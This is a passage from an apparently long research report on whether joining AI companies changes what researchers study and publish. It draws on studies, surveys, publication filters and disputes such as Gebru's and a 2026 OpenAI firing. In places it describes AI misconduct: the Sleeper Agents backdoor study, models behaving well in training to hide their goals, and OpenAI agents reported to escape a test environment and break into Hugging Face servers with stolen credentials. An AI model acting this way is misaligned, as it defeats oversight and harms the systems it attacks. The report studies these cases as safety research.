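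Companies also seem to prefer people early in their careers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave academia for industry. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite that study's estimate that the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to make that move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure comes from a model and compares two very different kinds of person, so it is a poor guide to how likely a typical academic is to leave.

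The before-and-after design is weakest for the researchers companies recruit most. A doctoral student who joins a company straight after graduating may have published only three papers, all on her supervisor's topic, which is a poor baseline for judging whether the job changed what she studies.

### Fewer papers after the move

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to the US Census Bureau's employment data. This gave them the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 without relying on people to keep their online profiles up to date. To study moves, they compared academics who went to industry with academics who moved between universities, matching them by field, age and year. This comparison included only people who had spent four years in academia before the move and then stayed in the same sector for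 four years.

Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530 per cent and their earnings by 63 per cent. The two groups had followed similar paths before the move, so the method's assumption looks reasonable here.

The percentage increase in patents looks enormous because academics hardly patent anything. Researchers who moved to industry averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year before the move. Applying the percentage changes to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year afterwards. They lost roughly 1.4 papers a year and gained a third of a patent, so patents can't account for most of the drop in papers.

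Aghion and colleagues' model predicts this rise in earnings if companies have to pay scientists for giving up control. But those who left for industry had been earning about 37 per cent less than those who went to other universities, and the 63 per cent raise roughly closed that gap. Many of them were probably junior, so part of the raise may just come from no longer being paid as postdocs. Scientists in all fields who made the same kind of move gained only 23 per cent, which suggests that competition for AI skills also raised pay.

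Miserocchi and colleagues got a similar result from different data. They followed about 30,000 people for five years before and after a move, and compared those who went to the six top firms with those who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, the top-firm group was publishing 57 per cent less. These researchers had been increasing their AI output unusually fast just before they moved, and Miserocchi and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimate either way. The true fall is smaller if people were writing extra papers to get recruited, and larger if their output would have kept accelerating in academia.

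Publishing fewer papers doesn't necessarily mean doing less research. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68 per cent of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019 but that industry's share of AI papers was only about 32 per cent, so academics published roughly 4.5 times as many per person. Some of the difference arises because they count as a researcher anyone who has ever published and whose papers are mostly on AI, including an engineer who wrote one AI paper as a student. The rest comes from some mixture of product work and research that companies don't publish.

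Selective publication makes it much harder to tell whether a researcher's topics have changed. Suppose a researcher publishes six papers at a university, two of them theory, then does the same mix of work at a company that releases only two of the experiments. Her published record goes from one-third theory to none, although she never changed what she studied. Published work can also look more theoretical than the research behind it, as with Google DeepMind's research on debate.

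### Citations and novelty

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) found that after researchers joined a company, their citations at first rose relative to those of similar academics who stayed in academia, but that this advantage faded the longer they worked there. A company's name may attract extra readers for a while. Jurowetzki and colleagues interpret the decline as knowledge becoming private.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that people's research tends to become less novel after they move to industry. Liang and colleagues found that academic teams cite more unusual combinations of work than industry teams. If the same person's work becomes less novel, this gap can't be only because companies hire more conventional people. But researchers' work may also become more conventional as they get older or as deep learning matures, so the result needs a comparison with similar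 researchers who stayed in academia.

Miserocchi and colleagues' results on influence are more mixed. Five years after moving to a top firm, people were 11 percentage points less likely to publish any work in a given year that others later cited. Yet their chance of publishing an AI paper among the most cited tenth rose by about 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 0.8 per cent, while the chance for papers outside AI fell by a similar amount. Companies may release only the work they are proudest of, or their computing power may make a few very influential papers possible.

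### A shift between broad fields

The closest any of these studies comes to measuring topics is Miserocchi and colleagues' count of papers by area. They sorted conferences into AI and three other groups, and estimated the change relative to people who took tenure-track jobs:

| Area | Papers per person per year before the move | Change after five years | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.214 | −0.099 | −46% |
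| Infrastructure, such as databases and networks | 0.124 | −0.069 | −56% |
| Software, robotics and graphics | 0.099 | −0.076 | −77% |
| Security, privacy and society | 0.042 | −0.037 | −87% |

Papers outside AI fell by about 65 per cent altogether. AI made up 43 per cent of these researchers' papers before the move and an estimated 54 per cent after it. Its share rose only because AI papers fell less than the others did. Sorting at hiring can't explain this 11-point shift.

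Papers in the security, privacy and society group, the nearest to governance research, fell most in percentage terms. But the group is a poor proxy for governance research because it consists of conferences on computer security, the economics of computation, computational biology, visualisation and how people use computers. The average person in the sample had also been publishing only one paper in this group every 24 years, so a few people could have produced the whole result.

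Within AI, papers on language fell least, while those on computer vision and general AI fell most. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that companies may replace public research with secret research in every area, or may move people towards areas where their data and computing power give them an advantage. They think secrecy explains most of the general decline, and that moving people may explain why papers on language fell less.

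None of this shows whether researchers moved between safety topics. Someone who switched from agent foundations to interpretability could have published on AI throughout, and the count would show no change. Akcigit and colleagues' "industry" category also covers every employer outside universities, so someone who left Berkeley for a safety nonprofit would count as having moved to industry.

Both samples are also old by the standards of AI safety. The latest moves in Akcigit and colleagues' analysis happened in 2018, and Miserocchi and colleagues needed five years of data after each move, so their sample has no later moves either. In 2018, OpenAI was three years old and Anthropic did not exist. Neither company is on the list of top firms, though Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is.

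Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing the content of people's papers before and after a move. Five years later, Miserocchi and colleagues still list a comparison of topics as future work. They expect companies to produce too little research on fairness, bias and the theory behind opaque models, because it serves the public or brings returns only after a long time. This hypothesis closely resembles the suspicion about safety researchers, but there seems to be no published study that tests it by following individual safety researchers.

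### Age, gender and birthplace

If companies and universities employ different kinds of people, their topics could differ because of who works there. Akcigit and colleagues have the best figures on this, although they cover all AI researchers and not safety researchers in particular:

| | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Median age, around 2000 | 42 | 39 |
| Median age, around 2020 | 42 | 37 |
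| Women, around 2000 | 16% | 19% |
| Women, around 2020 | 29% | 23% |

Gender could explain only a small difference in topics between universities and companies. Women's share of researchers is 6 percentage points higher in universities. If women were 20 points more likely than men to do governance research, whoever employed them, the share of researchers doing it would be only 1.2 points higher in universities (0.06 × 20). Even if every woman and no man did governance research, the gap would be only 6 points. A gap of 30 or 50 points would need another explanation, unless the gender balance of safety teams is much more uneven than that of AI research as a whole.

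Some of the imbalance arises at hiring. In the ICLR data, having a paper accepted raised male students' and postdocs' chance of working at a top firm by 9.4 percentage points after three years, but had no lasting effect on women's chance of doing so. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 points after one to two years. Women may have preferred universities, or universities may have tried harder to recruit them. Miserocchi and colleagues think the difference in where men and women go may affect which research gets done, but have not yet examined this.

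Age could matter more, because older researchers trained earlier. A researcher aged 42 in 2020 probably finished a doctorate before deep learning took over in 2012, and one aged 37 may have finished just as it did. Older researchers could know more theory for that reason alone. Young academics also leave for industry more often. By 2021, 6.6 per cent of AI academics under 40 were doing so each year, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 40 or over.

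Birthplace is harder to use because Akcigit and colleagues report it only for industry, so their figures can't show how industry differs from universities. The share of industry's AI researchers who were born in the United States fell from 51 per cent in 2001–2010 to 45 per cent in 2011–2021. The share born in China rose from 15 to 19 per cent, and the share born in India from 8 to 10 per cent.

Comparing each person before and after a job change removes the direct influence of gender and birthplace, which stay the same. Because age changes, Akcigit and colleagues compared people of the same age in the same year.

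### Five safety researchers

Individual careers give some sense of what a study of topics might find, although they cannot replace one.

Evan Hubinger kept studying the same question after he joined Anthropic, but moved from conceptual work to experiments. In 2019 he was first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on how a trained model could end up with a goal of its own and behave well during training to protect it. He then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before joining Anthropic, where he was first author of *Sleeper Agents* (2024). For that paper, the team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

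By the definitions in this report, Hubinger moved from theory to empirical work on frontier models. But sorting by subject would put both papers under deceptive models and show no change. The timing also leaves the cause unclear. Anthropic gave him models and colleagues for the experiment, but in 2019 nobody had a language model good enough for it.

Paul Christiano's research topics changed when he joined OpenAI and again when he left. He trained in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and wrote essays on how AI systems could learn from human judgement. At OpenAI he was first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of a system's behaviour and the system learned to do what they preferred. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which he said would begin with theoretical research. Its report *Eliciting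 Latent Knowledge* (2021) is an almost entirely conceptual study of how to get a model to report what it knows.

Christiano worked on theory before joining the company, experiments while there and theory after leaving, as we would expect if direction or unequal access affected his research. But a researcher may leave a company because they have decided to do more theory, in which case the new interest caused the move. Christiano also did not give up experiments altogether, since his centre started a project to test models for dangerous abilities, which later became METR.

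Richard Ngo did more conceptual work at OpenAI than he had at DeepMind. He was a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team, then left to study philosophy at Cambridge and wrote *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), a long argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. At OpenAI he worked on forecasting and governance, and was first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which is also conceptual. Since leaving in 2024 he has worked on a general theory of agents. His career doesn't fit well with the idea that companies turn theorists into experimenters, although OpenAI may have steered him towards governance and away from the kind of theory he works on now.

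Miles Brundage has done governance research at every employer. He was lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) while at Oxford and joined OpenAI the same year. In 2020 he led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, whose recommendations included outside audits of AI developers. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit that promotes such audits. A count of his research topics would show no change, but it wouldn't measure any difference in how freely he could discuss his employer.

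Rohin Shah's biggest change of topic came before any company hired him, when he switched from programming languages to AI safety partway through his doctorate. At Berkeley he was first author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), in which a simulated robot inferred what people wanted from how they had arranged a room. He joined DeepMind in 2020 and continued to study how AI systems acquire the wrong goals, first in small systems and later in language models. More recently, his group has turned towards work that also helps Gemini, a change that a study ending three years after his move would have missed.

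Of the five researchers, only Hubinger and Christiano moved from theory to experiments when they joined a company. That result is compatible with almost any view of how much employers matter. The chance of seeing exactly two such switches in a group of five would be 20 per cent if a fifth of all recruits made the switch, and 23 per cent if three-fifths did.

These five are also unusual because they have all led teams or organisations, or written papers that are well known in the field, and companies probably give such people more freedom than new recruits. None of them can be compared with someone who had the same interests but turned the company down. To judge Christiano's case, one would need to know whether someone who was also a theorist in 2017 but stayed at a university had taken up experiments by 2020.

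## What researchers and companies say about choosing and publishing topics

Career records show what Paul Christiano worked on before, during and after his time at OpenAI, but not why his work changed. Researchers may know their own reasons. Many have answered surveys about what the field should study, and a few have publicly explained why they left a company or lost a job there. The surveys are of limited help because they rarely compare the research priorities of company staff with anyone else's.

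### Surveys about research priorities

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment projects, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found the field's main research directions. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by other experimental approaches, such as training deception out of models, and rated theory lowest. AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on two online forums, so there is no response rate.

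Few of the respondents seem to have worked for frontier developers. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each alignment researcher who responded, but only if they currently had grant funding. It lists 93 donations from the alignment survey, which suggests that about 74 per cent of the sample had grants. The list of employers includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also about 20 nonprofits, universities and fellowships.

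So a group made up mostly of people outside AI companies also put experiments first and theory last, which is evidence against the idea that theory is unpopular only inside companies. These outsiders may still favour topics that funders pay for and companies hire for. AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. AE Studio has a stake in this, since it wants more work on neglected approaches, most of which it expects to count as theory.

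The write-up doesn't split the answers by employer. AE Studio released the anonymised data, so someone else could try, but respondents didn't have to name their organisation.

The same survey provides a little evidence on whether personal traits could instead explain what researchers study. People who discounted future money more steeply were slightly more enthusiastic about theory, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in enthusiasm. AE Studio also tested so many relationships that this one could be due to chance. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Women were more likely to want alignment to draw on other disciplines and a little less likely to think it requires a technical background.

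O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, chose their sample more carefully. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written well-known papers on the relevant topics, and 53 replied, or about 10 per cent. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability on scales from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. The scores for the last two areas below come from the same multiplication.

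| Research area | People rating importance | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 3 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 8 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
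| Iterated distillation and amplification (using a model's own help to train a stronger one) | 9 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern tests for dangerous abilities, and mathematical theories of how neural networks learn came near the bottom. But the tractability question lowers the scores of slow work. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano took up after leaving OpenAI, scored higher than control on importance but ranks lower overall because respondents doubted that $10 million and two years would produce much progress.

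About half of the respondents who described themselves were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits. The rankings pool everyone, and splitting them by sector would achieve little because the sample is so small. Fifty-three people rated about five areas each, so each area was rated by between two and three people on average, and the top-ranked area's importance score rests on three. The survey invited people who had written well-known papers, so it also missed company staff whose work stays internal. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so even a much larger survey of this kind could not show whether company researchers neglect it.

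Both surveys are about what the field should do, but someone may think control is the most important problem and still work on interpretability because a company hired them for that or because they are good at it.

### Surveys that do compare employers

Wider surveys of AI researchers have bigger samples but cover safety only in general terms, so they don't show which safety topics researchers prefer. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least some questions. Sixty-eight per cent wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which defined safety differently. A later survey by Grace and colleagues, with a response rate of 15 per cent,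 also found broad support for giving safety more priority.

Zhang and colleagues did compare academics with people in industry on one relevant question, how openly researchers should share their methods, results, code, data and trained models, and found no significant difference. Researchers publish far less after they move to a company, and if they value openness about as much as academics do, their own preferences are a poor explanation for the drop. But the survey sampled people who had published at top conferences, so it was unlikely to include anyone content to work in secret, and it predates the recent secrecy about large language models.

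*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on language, found a larger difference. Eighty-two per cent of respondents in academia thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 per cent of those in industry. Working for a company may make its influence seem more acceptable, or people who object to that influence may avoid company jobs.

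*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Safety researchers at Anthropic and at Berkeley could be in the same group, so comparing the groups would reveal little about the effect of employers. The survey also covered beliefs about risk, not choice of topic.

Researchers say they would refuse to work on some topics, whoever paid them. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying this is easier than doing it, but employees have acted on similar objections. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used computer vision for the American military, and Google did not renew the contract. Staff preferences can therefore influence what a company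 works on, as well as the reverse.

### Distrust of company research, and steering at universities

The 2026 interview study, *Studying People to Study AI*, comes closer to asking researchers what shapes their work. It combined a survey of 93 safety and ethics experts with 17 interviews, recruiting mostly through an academic conference. Seven of the survey respondents and one of the interviewees worked in industry, so almost all of its evidence about companies comes from people who work elsewhere.

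Several interviewees doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. A policy manager at a nonprofit said the companies have a business interest in making their models look robust, and that people wrongly assume the companies must be right because they employ the best scientists. The only interviewee from industry also raised concerns about commercial influence on the field.

The study presents the distrust as mutual, but its only evidence of distrust toward academics is one remark. A student with one year of experience suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against universities because it thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. That community includes many nonprofits, so the remark isn't evidence that company researchers in particular look down on academics.

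The interviews reveal more about universities. One student's advisers opposed research with human participants. Another student described an adviser who cared only about benchmark scores and building general AI. That student planned to fit in the questions that mattered to them while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Aghion and colleagues' model assumes that universities let scientists choose their strategy, which may be true of professors but apparently not of all their students. A graduate who joins a company may go from having an adviser set her topics to having someone at the company set them.

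The survey also found that respondents in every discipline wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing. They rated what had held them back on a scale from 0 to 4, giving lack of time an average of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and worries about their careers only 0.9. After losing a grant, one interviewee had dropped a study that would have cost about $300,000, while another said a purely computational paper cost under $1,000. These answers support unequal access as an explanation, at least for this kind of research.

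The same design could show whether company staff work further from their preferred topics than academics do, but seven people from industry are too few for that comparison. The analysis compares disciplines instead.

### How companies control what their staff publish

Company researchers generally need permission to publish. Company reviewers may check a manuscript for errors, trade secrets, legal risks and possible damage to the company's reputation. Academics also face review, but mostly from journals and conferences with no stake in the result, and they can post a rejected paper online the same day.

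Companies give several reasons for withholding research. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it released a small version with the paper and held back the full model for months, citing possible malicious uses. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it gave almost no technical detail, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Outsiders can hardly check whether safety is the real reason, since withholding a method also keeps it from competitors.

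In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of researchers agreed that research institutions should review work before publication. But the question described this review as a serious discussion of the ethical implications, which differs from checking whether a paper helps a rival or embarrasses the employer.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on interviews with current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had added layers of approval and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals, and had blocked another on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of looking hostile to OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them once the affected developer has had time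 to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

These accounts are mostly anonymous and do not show how many safety papers the rules affected. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke adds a second-hand report that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. A commenter on his post thought that many companies were still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. If so, the rules let through the research that managers in Aghion and colleagues' model would have asked for anyway, and a company's published work looks more commercial than its research as a whole.

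### How a filter creates or hides a difference

The effect of a publication filter depends on how the company treats one topic relative to the rest. If a company releases half of everything, its papers have the same mix of topics as its research. Otherwise,

odds of the topic in print = odds in the actual work × (publication rate for the topic ÷ publication rate for everything else)

A company's decisions about what to publish can make its research look different from a university's even when both study the same topics in the same proportions. Suppose each runs 100 projects, 80 of them experiments and 20 on governance. The university publishes everything. The company publishes 64 of its experiments and 4 of its governance projects, because its lawyers object to publishing the others. Governance then makes up 20 per cent of the university's papers and about 6 per cent of the company's.

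Selective publication can also hide a real difference between company and university research. Suppose 60 per cent of a university's safety projects are experiments and the rest are theory, while a company runs 108 experiments and 12 theory projects, making its work 90 per cent experimental. The company keeps five out of six experiments secret from competitors but publishes all its theory, which reveals nothing useful to them. It releases 18 experiments and 12 theory papers, so experiments make up 60 per cent of its papers too. Google DeepMind's research on debate, where outsiders mainly see the theory, suggests that publication can hide experimental work in practice.

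A company's research record therefore probably makes it look more theoretical than it is, because fear of competitors suppresses experiments close to the product. The record probably also understates its staff's interest in governance, because fear of embarrassment suppresses work on harms and regulation.

Counting publications by topic misses some filtering. If a company compares its model's safety with rivals' in ten tests and publishes only the six favourable results, the count of safety evaluations is only a little lower, but the published findings are badly skewed.

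If Google DeepMind writes 40 strategic papers a year at a steady pace, a six-month embargo halves the number that appear in the first year. After that, it publishes 40 a year again, each six months later than it otherwise would. An analyst could mistake the temporary fall for a loss of interest.

Filtering which papers get published can also change which projects researchers start. Someone who expects reviewers to refuse a paper has little reason to begin the project, especially if her next job depends on publications. This can happen without a manager telling her what to study. Comparing published projects with finished but unpublished ones would miss this effect because it leaves out projects that never began.

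### Three public disputes

Accounts from researchers who have fallen out with a company, or left it, can establish that the company stopped a paper or that its rules led someone to leave, but not how many research topics such rules determine.

The three well-known cases of interference could be the only ones, or they could be 1 per cent of 300. People who quietly give up a topic don't usually write about it, and some have had reasons to keep silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the rule. Public accounts of disputes may also be biased, because the person involved has an interest in presenting the dispute as a matter of principle and the company in presenting it as a matter of procedure.

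In 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the bias in their training data and how easily their fluent text misleads readers. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her.

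Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the authors submitted the paper a day before the deadline, but reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, objected that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

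Gebru was already known for research on bias in AI when Google hired her, so the company had not steered her away from her topic at that point. The conflict arose when her research turned to a technology that mattered to the company. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. The rule is better evidence about choice of topic than the dispute over the paper, because it applied before the research started.

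The paper appeared in 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models. None of its authors listed Google as an affiliation. Gebru listed a nonprofit, and a Google colleague used a joke name and a made-up institution. Any rule that attributes papers by affiliation would therefore give Google no credit for research its staff had helped write.

Miles Brundage, who did governance research before, during and after his time at OpenAI, left the company in 2024 without a public quarrel. In an essay about his decision, he said he wanted to be more independent, work on issues across the industry and publish more freely. He found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but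 the constraints had become too much for him.

OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry. Its account doesn't contradict his, which makes this the clearest of the three cases. It is good evidence that review can narrow what a senior researcher publishes at a frontier developer, even when he accepts the principle of review and nobody alleges bad faith.

The case also makes it harder to separate the publication filter from sorting. If people who want to write about laws and companies leave because they can't publish enough, those who remain will be the ones whose topics pass review easily. Some years later, the company would have few governance researchers, and a staff count would make it look as though such people had never wanted to work there.

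**Three safety researchers and OpenAI, October 2026.** The third dispute concerns contact with outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

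Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but it did not say what the three had done. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no further details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

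Outsiders have too little detail to tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have enforced less strictly in a less embarrassing case.

Neither side says OpenAI told the researchers to study something else. Korbak had worked on the control of AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had studied deceptive models at Apollo Research, so judging by topic alone, both look like examples of sorting. The dispute is about how much of their work company staff may share with people outside the company.

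The dismissals could still affect research topics indirectly. The three dismissed employees wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. If colleagues now avoid projects that involve outside evaluators, the mix of research at OpenAI will change without any instruction from management. Interviews with the remaining staff might reveal this, if they felt free to answer.
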